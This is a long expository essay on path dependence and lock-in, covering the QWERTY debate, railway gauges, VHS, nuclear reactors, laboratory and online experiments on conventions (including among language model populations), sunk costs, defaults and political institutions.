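In early Remington typewriters, 44 typebars hung in a circle, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam. Digits and punctuation marks separated some of the letters, but others had to hang side by side. To study the origin of the QWERTY layout, the economist Neil Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. This happens 146 times with QWERTY and 5,599 times with an alphabetical layout, which Sholes is thought to have started with.

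In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he did the same for Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* on a later Remington. The totals were 158 for QWERTY, 9,649 for the alphabetical layout and 5,099 for Dvorak's. QWERTY was therefore an excellent keyboard for the machine Sholes had, and Dvorak's would have jammed much more often.

These counts also undermine the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. The arrangement let them type quickly without jams, so he had no need to slow them, and in an 1877 letter he worried about losing a twelfth of a second per keystroke.

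Kay tested another story, which David had repeated, that Remington put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. He found that a random arrangement would put all seven letters in the top row only about once in 5,000 times. But people noticed this pattern after looking at the keyboard, and they might have noticed many other words instead, so the low odds are weaker evidence for the story than they seem.

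In 2011 Kay thought his results strongly supported David and Arthur, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY was neither an accident nor a case of path dependence. They read about 600 letters, patents and business papers of Sholes and his partner James Densmore, and found only a few minor references to the keyboard's design. They think the partners were protecting a trade secret, the rule that typebars should be neighbours only if their letters rarely occur together. A patent on the layout would have revealed the rule to competitors.

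The partners may well have had a secret rule for arranging the keys, but their silence is weak evidence for it. Someone who kept swapping keys until the typewriter stopped jamming could have reached much the same layout without a rule, and so would have had nothing to write down. In 1872, Densmore told his stepson in a private letter that the latest change of keyboard made "little or no difference", though it was better to have all the machines alike. He would be unlikely to say this if he thought the arrangement of the keys was crucial to the business.

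A keyboard layout can be well engineered for typebars and still be an accident from the point of view of laptop users, because laptops have no typebars. Kay could therefore use nearly the same counts to support David in 2011 and to oppose him in 2025.

French speakers in different countries provide better evidence of path dependence. Most type on AZERTY in France, QWERTZ in Switzerland and a version of QWERTY in Quebec, though they use the same computers and write nearly the same words. Kay shows that each European layout also separated the typebars most likely to jam in its own language, but that no longer matters on computers. The differences persist because people learn the layout on the machines around them, and manufacturers supply the layout that local buyers already know.

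Chance may not have decided which keyboard prevailed in the 1890s. According to a popular history, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, happened to use a QWERTY Remington when he won a speed contest in Cincinnati in 1888. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many contests, with several fast typists using different machines. McGurrin won one of these at 95.8 words a minute, but the runner-up typed 95.2. In a separate demonstration, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard.

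Liebowitz and Margolis inferred from typing contests that other keyboards had competed with QWERTY and failed to surpass it. The contests refute the story that a single 1888 match in Cincinnati established QWERTY, but they compared typists and machines as well as layouts, and Osborne's score is little evidence that QWERTY was the fastest layout.

### Is QWERTY inferior?

The Dvorak keyboard is probably a little faster than QWERTY for a trained typist using both hands. Kay lists three ergonomic studies, all cited by Liebowitz and Margolis, that found Dvorak faster by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. Liebowitz and Margolis did not consider this a clear advantage. Kay replied in 2011 that a competitive market should reward small advantages like these, so something must have blocked the better layout.

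Galbraith and Kay later disputed even this small advantage. They point out that typing is faster when the hands alternate, and that on QWERTY the hands alternate for six of the ten most common letter pairs and four of the five most common triples. But fifteen letter combinations are a small sample for judging a keyboard, and Galbraith and Kay also cite a model of finger movement that slightly favours Dvorak.

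The difference between layouts may be greater for people who can type with only one hand. Anson, Simpson and colleagues compared layouts for these typists, controlling for earlier practice on QWERTY. The one-handed Dvorak layouts were faster from the beginning, and their advantage grew with use.

Almost all of this research compares QWERTY with Dvorak's layout, which did not exist when QWERTY became the standard. Buyers in the 1890s could have chosen the Ideal keyboard instead, but none of the four trials included it. This matters for the strongest criticism of David. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois, 2009) argued that defending David requires showing third-degree path dependence, meaning a remediable loss. Comparisons with Dvorak's layout cannot show such a loss, because nobody could have chosen that layout in 1895.

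### Would switching pay?

An inferior keyboard can still not be worth replacing. Suppose a professional who types for 1,500 hours a year would be 5 percent faster on Dvorak. She would save about 71 hours a year, so if retraining took 100 hours, she would make up the time in about 17 months. If she were only 2.3 percent faster, it would take about three years. Someone who types for only an hour each working day would need about nine years, even with a 5 percent gain.

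These figures overstate the case for Dvorak, because most of the typists in the trials had only just regained their old speed after 100 hours. They also leave out anything she would gain from 100 more hours of practice on QWERTY, although Strong found that typists did gain from such practice. So for most people who already touch-type, QWERTY is the sensible choice.

Children who had not learned either layout needed no retraining to use the Dvorak keyboard, but in the 1930s coordination was still an obstacle. Parkinson describes how schools in Tacoma, Washington, taught Dvorak to 2,700 students, who reportedly learned it in a third of the usual time. A newly elected official then asked local businesses how many Dvorak machines they had, and closed the classes when he learned they had none.

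That obstacle is much smaller now, since anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in a few minutes. Liebowitz and Margolis, and later Galbraith and Kay, take the fact that so few people do so as evidence that QWERTY is good enough. For beginners, that is a fair argument against any large loss. Galbraith and Kay also conclude that history no longer explains the layout, partly because any improvement would be too small to justify the complication of changing. But much of that complication comes from people having already learned QWERTY, and this learning effect is a mechanism of path dependence. David was right about how the standard persists, but he relied on a bad experiment to show that it does much harm.

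### Railway gauge

Keyboards are a difficult case because the supposed loss is so small. The physical differences and the problems caused by incompatibility are easier to see with railways. Stephenson's gauge had a serious rival while the network was still young. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted faster and steadier trains, so he built the Great Western Railway with rails about 7 feet apart. In trials for a government commission in 1845, his locomotives outran those on Stephenson's gauge.

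The commission accepted that Brunel's broad gauge was faster but still recommended Stephenson's narrower one. Britain had about 1,900 miles of the narrower gauge and 274 miles of the broad, and workers had to move goods between trains wherever the two met. In 1846 Parliament required the narrower gauge for most new lines, and the Great Western converted its last broad-gauge track in 1892. The lock-in came mainly from coordination between neighbouring lines, and the cost of replacing track and rolling stock reinforced it.

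Britain's loss from adopting Stephenson's gauge is harder to estimate. A broader track needs wider curves and more land, and a locomotive's speed in 1845 might have depended as much on its builder as on its gauge. Few of the later engineers who preferred a broader gauge wanted 7 feet.

Puffert found that early railways in North America used at least six gauges. Builders often chose the gauge their engineer knew, and later lines in the same region matched their neighbours. Much of the South used a 5-foot gauge. The difference did little harm while southern railways mainly carried cotton to the nearest port, but it became expensive as trade with the North grew after the Civil War. Where the gauges met, workers had to reload the freight or lift each wagon onto different wheels.

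On 31 May and 1 June 1886, crews on the southern US railways moved one rail inwards by 3 inches along roughly 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for northern trains to use it. The crews had driven many of the new spikes in advance, and workshops had prepared wheels that could slide inwards on their axles. A few large lines had already converted, the Illinois Central in 1881 and the Mobile and Ohio in 1885, so the remaining railways risked losing traffic to them.

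The keyboard case lacks several features of this switch. The railways were few enough for their managers to meet in one place and agree on a date. They also belonged to a cartel that already set freight rates for its members. Narrowing the track was fairly cheap because every bridge and tunnel was still wide enough. The companies could also hire crews to move the rails, while typists have to learn a new keyboard themselves.

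In *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020), Daniel Gross compared freight records from before and after the gauge conversion. He found that traffic moved from steamships to railways, but total shipments and prices on the routes he studied did not change. He thinks the cartel helped make the conversion possible and kept its benefits from reaching customers. Being well organised can therefore let a group escape a bad standard without most of the gains going to the public.

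Old gauges have survived where a region's network is larger or the neighbouring traffic is less valuable. Most of Spain's conventional lines still use a broad gauge, although the country built its main high-speed lines to the standard one. Some Spanish trains can adjust the distance between their wheels when they move between the two. Such adapters make incompatibility less of a problem, which weakens the case for replacing the old system.

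### VHS and Betamax

People often cite home video recorders as another case where the better product lost. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and its rival JVC followed in 1976 with VHS, which used incompatible cassettes. Video shops preferred to stock films in the format that more of their customers could play, and customers preferred the format with more films, which created a coordination effect. By 1988 Sony was making VHS recorders too.

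Arthur used this example in 1990, but he added that the market had chosen badly only if Betamax was technically superior, as some claimed. The claims were mostly about picture quality. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in the Reason article that many buyers preferred VHS because it could record for longer. The first Betamax cassettes lasted one hour, which was not enough for a film, and the first VHS cassettes lasted two. They also pointed out that Betamax had been on the market first, so it would have won if an early lead were always decisive.

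In *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (1992), Michael Cusumano, Yiorgos Mylonadis and Richard Rosenbloom put more weight on alliances. JVC persuaded many other manufacturers to adopt VHS, which gave the format more factories and sales outlets. VHS was already ahead when film rental became a large business in the 1980s, and rental then helped turn that lead into a complete victory. In this account, increasing returns explain why one format took the whole market, while the longer tapes and JVC's partners explain why that format was VHS. There is no good evidence that most buyers would have been better off with Betamax.

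VHS did not stay locked in for long either. When DVDs arrived in the late 1990s, a household could add a DVD player and keep using its old tapes, and shops could stock both. As with Page's two typewriters, owning one did not rule out owning the other. DVDs were also much better in ways everyone could see, and film studios had a strong interest in selling them, so somebody was willing to pay for the transition.

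### Light-water reactors

A nuclear power station costs billions and lasts for decades, so choosing the wrong reactor would be far more expensive than choosing the wrong cassette format. More than four in five of today's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s, engineers also considered reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and reactors that combined graphite with gas cooling.

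In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Robin Cowan traced the success of light-water reactors to submarines. The US Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull, and a pressurised light-water design was compact. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's programme had the most experience. The station at Shippingport, which opened in 1957, used the same type of reactor.

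Learning effects then reinforced light water's lead. Engineers applied what they learned from each new light-water plant to the next, while the alternatives remained less developed. Expectations also helped. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered American utilities complete plants at a fixed price, and lost heavily on many of them. The low prices suggested to other buyers that light water was now a mature technology. In this case, the companies selling below cost owned the leading technology rather than a promising latecomer.

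Cowan thought that light-water reactors were probably not the best choice for power stations, and many engineers agreed with him. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran very reliably in their early decades. But Canada also had different operators and regulators, and we can't tell from its record how thousands more reactor-years would have improved the design or exposed its faults.

Britain provides evidence on the other side. It kept developing gas-cooled reactors after most countries had turned to light water, and the results were often dismal. Construction of Dungeness B began in 1965, but the station produced no electricity until 1983. A defender of gas cooling could answer that Britain built only a few stations and that competing consortia used different designs, so engineers never had a fair chance to learn from repetition. That is a reasonable answer, but a similar defence could be made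 of almost any technology that lost to a rival.

Switching reactor designs is hard even if Cowan is right. The first company to build a different reactor has to pay for the early mistakes, while later builders get much of the benefit. It also needs new fuel supplies, trained operators and approval from regulators who have mostly worked with light-water reactors. A government can pay these costs, as Britain's did, but it has to decide before anyone knows how good the alternative will become.

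### The limits of famous cases

Historians chose these examples because the outcomes looked strange, and economists repeated them because they made good stories, so they are not a random sample. Suppose that 1,000 contests between technologies have each set a standard, and that five ended badly. If writers find all five, readers will see one bad outcome after another without learning that the rate is half a percent. David acknowledged in 1985 that his story could not establish how much of the world works the same way, although he believed that many more such cases were waiting to be found.

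His critics Liebowitz and Margolis also choose their examples, listing products that quickly gave way to better ones, such as DOS, which lost out to Windows. Neither this list nor a list of failures can show how common lock-in is, because the examples were chosen by their outcomes. To estimate that, someone would have to define a set of technologies before knowing how each contest ended, and then follow all of them.

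Selection can also hide cases of lock-in. People know about Dvorak's keyboard because he built it and campaigned for it for decades. If a standard discourages inventors from designing an alternative, there will be nothing to test, as the Navy tested Dvorak's keyboard, and historians will probably never hear of the case. The famous cases could therefore make lock-in seem either more or less common than it is.

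Even in a well-documented case, nobody can observe the path that the market did not take. This problem is worst for technologies that improve most with use. A keyboard layout doesn't improve when more people use it, so a researcher could still randomly assign beginners to learn QWERTY or Dvorak and find out which is better. Researchers can't run such a test on reactors, because gas-cooled reactors got little investment and Cowan's argument is about how they would have developed with a lot.

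This limit applies less to technologies that competed in many separate regions. Different countries settled on different railway gauges, and French speakers in different regions settled on different keyboards, which is strong evidence that more than one outcome was possible. Light-water reactors and VHS spread through what was nearly a single world market, so their histories allow little comparison of this kind. Researchers can create the comparison in a laboratory by starting the same market repeatedly, as Hossain and Morgan did with competing platforms.

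## Laboratory experiments on getting stuck with early choices

In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether a head start could keep people on a worse product. Their 80 participants played in markets of four, each with two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods. After that, every player chose between platforms A and B in each period. Players earned more if players of the other type were on the same platform, and less if they had to compete there with the other player of their own type.

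Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the payoffs. In the version where A is better, a player earned these points per period, after paying the platform's access fee:

| Other players on the same platform | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One of the other type | 7 | 5 |
| One of each type | 4 | 2 |
| Two of the other type | 10 | 8 |
| All three | 9 | 7 |

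If all four players start on B, each earns 7. Each would earn 9 if they all moved to A, but anyone who moves alone gets only 1. A player who moves first gives up 6 points and then needs three periods with everyone on A to earn them back.

Each of the 60 markets settled on a single platform, and it was never the worse one. When the better platform opened second and cost more to join, it still won 90 percent of the players after four periods, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY outcome "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* that the theory should probably be abandoned, although he made an exception for languages because switching between them is hard.

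Like people switching languages, the touch typists in David's account would have had to learn something new to switch keyboards. Hossain and Morgan's players had nothing to learn and could switch back in the next period if a move went badly. They could also see from the payoffs which platform was better, which a typewriter buyer in 1890 could not.

Tom Bozzo objected in a blog post that the experiment had no increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. A platform's value depended only on who was using it in that period, so past adoptions added nothing. The same four players were also present throughout, so no lucky run of early arrivals could carry one platform past Arthur's barriers. But Bozzo was wrong to treat the move to the better platform as the game's only equilibrium, because everyone staying on B is also a state in which no player gains by switching alone. The experiment is therefore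 a fair test of the coordination effect by itself, and that effect did not trap four people who knew which option was better and could try it without losing much.

### A tempting payoff

Heggedal and Helland repeated the game with Norwegian students and got the same result. They then raised a single payoff from 8 points to 19, the one for a player on the worse platform with both players of the other type and no competitor. The better platform's share fell below 30 percent in the last ten periods. The change should make no difference to players who think ahead, because the competitor earns only 1 point alone on the other platform and would gain by coming back. But the students tended to repeat choices that had earned them many points before, even if only by luck.

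However, they did not become locked in to the worse platform. The last set of markets did not settle on any platform, and 27 percent of the players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs.

A head start for the worse platform made players about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one. With the original payoffs, the estimate was 9 points but less certain.

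### The same songs in eight worlds

People who download music gain nothing by choosing the same songs as others, but they may still follow the crowd. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

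A song's success varied a good deal from one world to another, so quality alone did not decide it. The researchers measured quality by how often people downloaded a song when they could not see the counts. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The results were even less predictable in a second experiment, in which the website listed the songs in order of popularity.

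In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs tended to regain their popularity.

### Which party backs what

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same method to study how political parties come to hold their positions. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight worlds, but not in the two control worlds, could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

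In the control worlds, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight they often did, but on 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. For example, Democrats supported a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it in one world, while the parties took the opposite sides in four others.

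The first ten people to answer had a large influence. The gap between the parties among these ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The later gap correlated much less with opinion in the control worlds, though the paper gives two different figures for that correlation, 0.18 and 0.43.

Macy and colleagues chose a display that would make early leads last. Their participants saw only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters didn't change what later participants saw unless they reversed the lead. In the music experiment, by contrast, each download of a neglected song raised its count and made the next visitor slightly more likely to try it. A later reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt found that the eight music worlds were drifting towards the choices of people who saw no counts.

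A second version of the experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would support each statement, and asked participants to explain their own party's position before giving an opinion. Social influence was weaker, and opinions in the control worlds predicted the results better than those of the first ten people. Early opinions therefore matter less when people stop to think about the issue. The researchers had picked statements on which few people held firm views, so the results are weak evidence about abortion or other long-standing disputes.

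### When a slight lead is enough

Only some experiments of this kind produce lasting majorities for the less appealing option. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The marginal majority effect*. In their model, people choose between options A and B one after another, and the chance that the next person chooses A depends on A's share of the choices so far. This chance equals the share in the basic Pólya urn, but in their model it can jump when A's share passes 50 percent, because some people simply choose whichever option is ahead.

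The size of this jump is the marginal majority effect, *M*. The difference in appeal, *d*, is how much more likely people are to choose B than A when the two are equally popular. If *M* is greater than *d*, A can stay ahead indefinitely even though people would otherwise prefer B.

Suppose two cafés open in the same street. When they are equally popular, 55 percent of new customers choose café B and 45 percent choose café A, so *d* is 0.1. If *M* is 0.2, a new customer chooses A with a probability of 55 percent when A is just ahead and 35 percent when it is just behind. So if A has had 51 percent of the customers so far, its share will tend to rise towards 55 percent. If *M* were only 0.05, customers would choose A just 47.5 percent of the time when it was slightly ahead, and A would lose its lead.

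The model also gives a minimum for the probability that A ends up ahead:

2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*]

With *M* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, this is 0.18/1.39, so the less appealing café stays ahead in at least 13 percent of such streets. It can keep a small majority for as long as new customers keep choosing the same way, but it doesn't drive the other café out of business, whereas the winner in Arthur's model would.

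Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on the 55 questions with enough data from three earlier experiments. The condition held for 29 questions, and in 28 of these the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world. This happened for only 5 of the 26 questions where the condition did not hold. Across all questions, the less appealing option finished ahead in 103 of 280 worlds when the condition held and in 8 of 249 when it did not.

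In one of the three experiments, van de Rijt asked people to choose between pairs of items such as paintings or songs. For each of seven questions, he gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 to 10 and then let 3,500 people choose. The more appealing option won every time. Many people were influenced by the majority, but not enough to outweigh the fairly large differences in appeal.

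This is good evidence for the condition, but it is weaker than 28 out of 29 suggests. The researchers mostly used the same answers to estimate *M* and *d* and to check the result. At least half of the 28 cases were statements from Macy's experiment, where the display made a bare majority look the same as a large one. Some of the other worlds had only 100 participants, so a few of the leads might have disappeared with more.

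However, the jump also appeared in a quiz whose participants could see the exact numbers. It was largest for geometry questions, which required expertise, and smaller for visual puzzles, which people could judge for themselves. An early lead probably lasts longest when few people can tell which option is better.

### How many people it takes to change a convention

Once everyone follows a convention, a single dissenter usually loses out by breaking it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how large a determined minority has to be to overturn a convention. They put 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both members typed a name for it, gaining money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Every group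 soon agreed on a name.

The researchers then added people who were instructed to always use the same alternative name. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25 and 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, one extra person in the minority was enough to change the outcome.

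A minority can win with far less than half the group because its members never give in, while everyone else responds to recent experience. By chance, some players meet several members of the minority in a short time and decide that the new name is the better choice. They then start using it, so their later partners hear it from them as well as from the minority.

Centola and colleagues warned that the 25 percent threshold is not universal. In their model, it is lower when people take fewer past rounds into account. Participants also had no reason to care about the old name except that others used it. Attachment to the old convention would raise the threshold, though only slightly in their calculations. But the new name was no better than the old one, and a minority promoting something better might need fewer people.

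### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models instead of people. They used three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. In a typical run, 24 copies of one model were paired at random, and the goal of each pair was to choose the same letter from a list of ten. Each copy had a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a larger group. Every population settled on one letter, in most cases within 15 rounds.

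The groups also had preferences that were not visible in a single copy. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, a copy of Llama 3.1 with no history picked each about half the time. After two failed matches in which it played M and then Q, it chose M 85 percent of the time. After two failed matches in which it played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Small asymmetries like this added up over many meetings, so the groups usually settled on M.

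They also affected how easily a convention could be overturned. For one model, committed copies had to make up only 2 percent of the population, which is one copy in a group of 48. For another, they had to make up 67 percent, which is a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it without any committed copies. Neither the 25 percent threshold from the human experiment nor the result for one language model can therefore be used to predict the result for another model.

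In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the models were developing conventions. Published research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so they may have been reproducing it. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy, and many correctly predicted that the group would end up agreeing. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising the game is not enough, because the models still have to adapt to the choices they encounter during play.

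Both points seem right. The models' familiarity with the research could explain why they reached agreement, and it makes them poor substitutes for people in an experiment on how human conventions form. But it doesn't explain why M beat Q, or why one model's convention was much more fragile than another's.

### When models and their users learn from each other

A language model learns from what people write, and people then learn from the model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could make a population confident in a false belief. In their formal model, many users and one AI system estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes new measurements, combines them with the AI system's advice, and reports the result to the system, which sends back an updated estimate. Users mistakenly treat this estimate as independent evidence, though it already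 contains their own earlier views.

Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *λ*₁ the weight that the AI system gives to each user's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI system's belief. Each trip round the loop multiplies the confidence that users put in by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this number is less than 1, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The new measurements soon count for almost nothing, and the group is stuck with whatever error it had at the start.

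With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the number is 4, and the group locks in to a false belief. Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition because both weights need only exceed 0.1. But that description depends on each user's weight staying the same as the group grows, and they accept that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI system averaged 100 users, each would have a weight of 0.01, so lock-in would require users to trust the AI system more than they trust themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns without human help.

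Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, held opinions on a controversial topic and consulted an "authority", another copy that knew only what the group believed. The opinions started in two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work in conversation as well as in equations, although the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority.

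Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT models. The range of ideas in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in some cases diversity rose over time. A new version can also attract different users or encourage people to try different tasks, so a sudden fall is only weak evidence that the model changed anyone's beliefs.

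### Sunk costs and defaults

A person can also stick with an earlier choice when nobody else is involved. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, describes an experiment in which a university theatre randomly charged season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. In the first half of the season, those who paid the full $15 went to about 4.1 plays each, compared with 3.3 in both discount groups. In the second half, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

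Later results are mixed. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Daniel Friedman and colleagues had people dig for treasure on virtual islands and found only small and erratic signs that they stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2021), David Ronayne, Daniel Sgroi and Anthony Tuckwell let people earn a lottery by working, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent refused, and the researchers attributed about a third of these refusals to people valuing things more once they own them.

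Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated it in 1988 with imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. An option became more popular when they described it as the current arrangement. Qinyu Xiao and colleagues repeated four of these scenarios in 2021 and found the bias in three, but not clearly in the fourth, a choice between car colours.

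The evidence on defaults is stronger. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50 to 75 percent, though the effect varied widely between studies. When researchers assign the default at random, they measure counterfactual persistence directly, at least over a short period. It is less clear what happens to a whole market when the default is removed. Kandula (2026), in *Competition by Design*, notes that there is little evidence on whether choice screens, which make people pick a search engine from a list, can reshape a market.

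Neither sunk costs nor defaults need increasing returns, and the theatre-goers' extra attendance faded over the season instead of growing.

### Which frictions hold people in place

The need to coordinate kept players using an established name for a face, because the alternative was no better and anyone who tried it alone lost money. But it did not keep four players on a worse platform when they could all see that a better one was available. Popularity can keep a less appealing option ahead, but mainly when the difference in appeal is small or hard to judge.

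Switching costs that rise over time are almost entirely missing from these experiments, although David and Pierson both treated them as central. A researcher could add them to Hossain and Morgan's game by making players practise a skill on the first platform for several hours and opening a better platform only once they were good at it. Vested interests are missing too, because players who did well on one platform could not spend their winnings on keeping the other closed.

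## Case histories of political institutions and vested interests

Political history is full of the rising switching costs and vested interests that laboratory experiments leave out. Pierson starts his argument by contrasting politics with markets. Someone with an annoying boss and bad pay can look for another job, but someone who dislikes a law has to obey it until enough other people want to change it.

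### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Governments mainly provide things that markets supply badly, such as defence and clean air. People benefit from these whether or not they pay, so governments rely on compulsion. Pierson identifies four features of this kind of activity that encourage increasing returns.

Most political aims need many people to act together, and the result is often all or nothing, since a bill either passes or fails. Working for a new party makes little sense unless others will do the same, so people try to guess what others will do, which favours existing parties. A new party also has to pay for offices and organisers before it has many members.

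Politics also involves many binding rules, and people arrange their lives around them whether they like them or not. A couple who took out a large mortgage because the interest was tax-deductible have good reason to defend the deduction, even if they think the country should never have introduced it.

People in office can use their authority to gain more of it. A party that narrowly wins an election might redraw the districts and win the next election easily. Pierson adds that power becomes harder to see as it becomes more unequal. If the opposition stops proposing bills it knows will fail, politics looks calmer, although one side now dominates. Political scientists call this the second face of power.

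Finally, politics is opaque. A shopkeeper soon knows whether a new product sells, but if crime falls after a police reform, nobody can be sure the reform caused it. Without prices or profits to guide them, people rely on the mental maps they already have.

Pierson then argues that mistakes are harder to correct in politics, partly because competition and learning are weak. An inefficient ministry does not lose its customers to a better one, and voters rarely find out which decision caused which result.

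Politicians also have short time horizons. Suppose a reform costs 10 a year for two years and then brings in 5 a year for twenty years. It gains 80 overall, but a politician who faces an election after two years can show voters only a loss of 20. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances, which he called "some other guy's problem".

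Decision rules also favour the status quo, often by design. One explanation, which Pierson takes from the political scientist Terry Moe, is that a governing party that expects to lose office may protect a new agency from the party's opponents so well that the party can no longer control the agency either.

But short horizons can also make painful reforms easier. In 1983, when the pension fund was months away from running out of money, Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67. The change did not reduce anyone's pension until 2000, when many of the politicians who had voted for it would be out of office.

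Pierson thinks that short horizons and supermajority rules intensify increasing returns. But both can also make a law hard to repeal without increasing returns, so a historian studying such a law still has to find out whether increasing returns are part of the reason.

### Why nobody invests in better institutions

Liebowitz and Margolis expected investors to back a superior technology even if it had a bad start. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better court system or raise venture capital to build one, because most of the gains go to people who never paid for it. Liebowitz and Margolis also took patents, property rights and capital markets for granted, but these are themselves institutions, and some countries have never managed to build them.

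Other incentives can partly substitute for a capital market in rewarding politicians for looking ahead. Delaware earns well over a billion dollars a year because companies from across the United States choose to register there, so it has a strong reason to keep its laws attractive, at least to the people who run companies. Pierson accepts that a far-sighted interest group could also reward politicians for looking ahead, but he doubts this works nearly as well as a capital market.

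An institution may also be hard to improve because it fits the others around it. Douglass North thought that a country's interdependent web of institutions produced "massive increasing returns". Suppose a country's companies train many apprentices, which they can afford because industry-wide wage agreements stop rivals from luring trained workers away with higher pay. Together, the two institutions are worth 8 to the economy. Training in colleges combined with individually negotiated wages would be worth 10, but any mixture of old and new is worth only 5, so a government that reforms either wages or training first makes things worse.

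Pierson uses such links to explain why rich countries still organise their economies so differently, despite decades of international competition. The explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because countries seldom replace all their linked institutions at once. East Germany came close in 1990, but it could adopt West Germany's existing laws, and West German taxpayers covered much of the cost.

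### A pension that is expensive to leave

The costs of switching can be calculated more exactly for state pensions. In a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensions. Suppose there is one worker for each retiree, and each worker pays 100, which goes straight to a retiree, and later receives 100 from the next generation. The country is considering switching to individual savings accounts, in which 100 would grow to 200 by the time a worker retires.

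The workers who make the switch pay 200. They owe 100 to today's retirees, who paid for the previous generation's pensions and have no accounts of their own, and they must save another 100 for themselves. In old age they receive 200. They pay an extra 100 and get an extra 100 back decades later, although they could have doubled that money by saving it privately. Every later generation pays 100 and receives 200.

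The government could borrow the 100 for today's retirees, so that nobody has to pay twice. But if it pays the same interest rate as the accounts earn, its debt will also double to 200 within a generation. It could then borrow 100 again and collect the other 100 from the new retirees, leaving them with 100, the same as they would have received from the old system.

The later generations' gains therefore come at the expense of the workers who pay twice. Discounted at the same interest rate, the gains are worth 25 for the first of these generations, 12.5 for the next, and so on. They add up to 50, which is exactly what the generation that pays twice loses. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, the old system in this example is not a remediable inefficiency, even though every generation except that one would prefer the new system. Accounts invested in shares might earn more than the government pays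 on its debt, but workers would also bear more risk.

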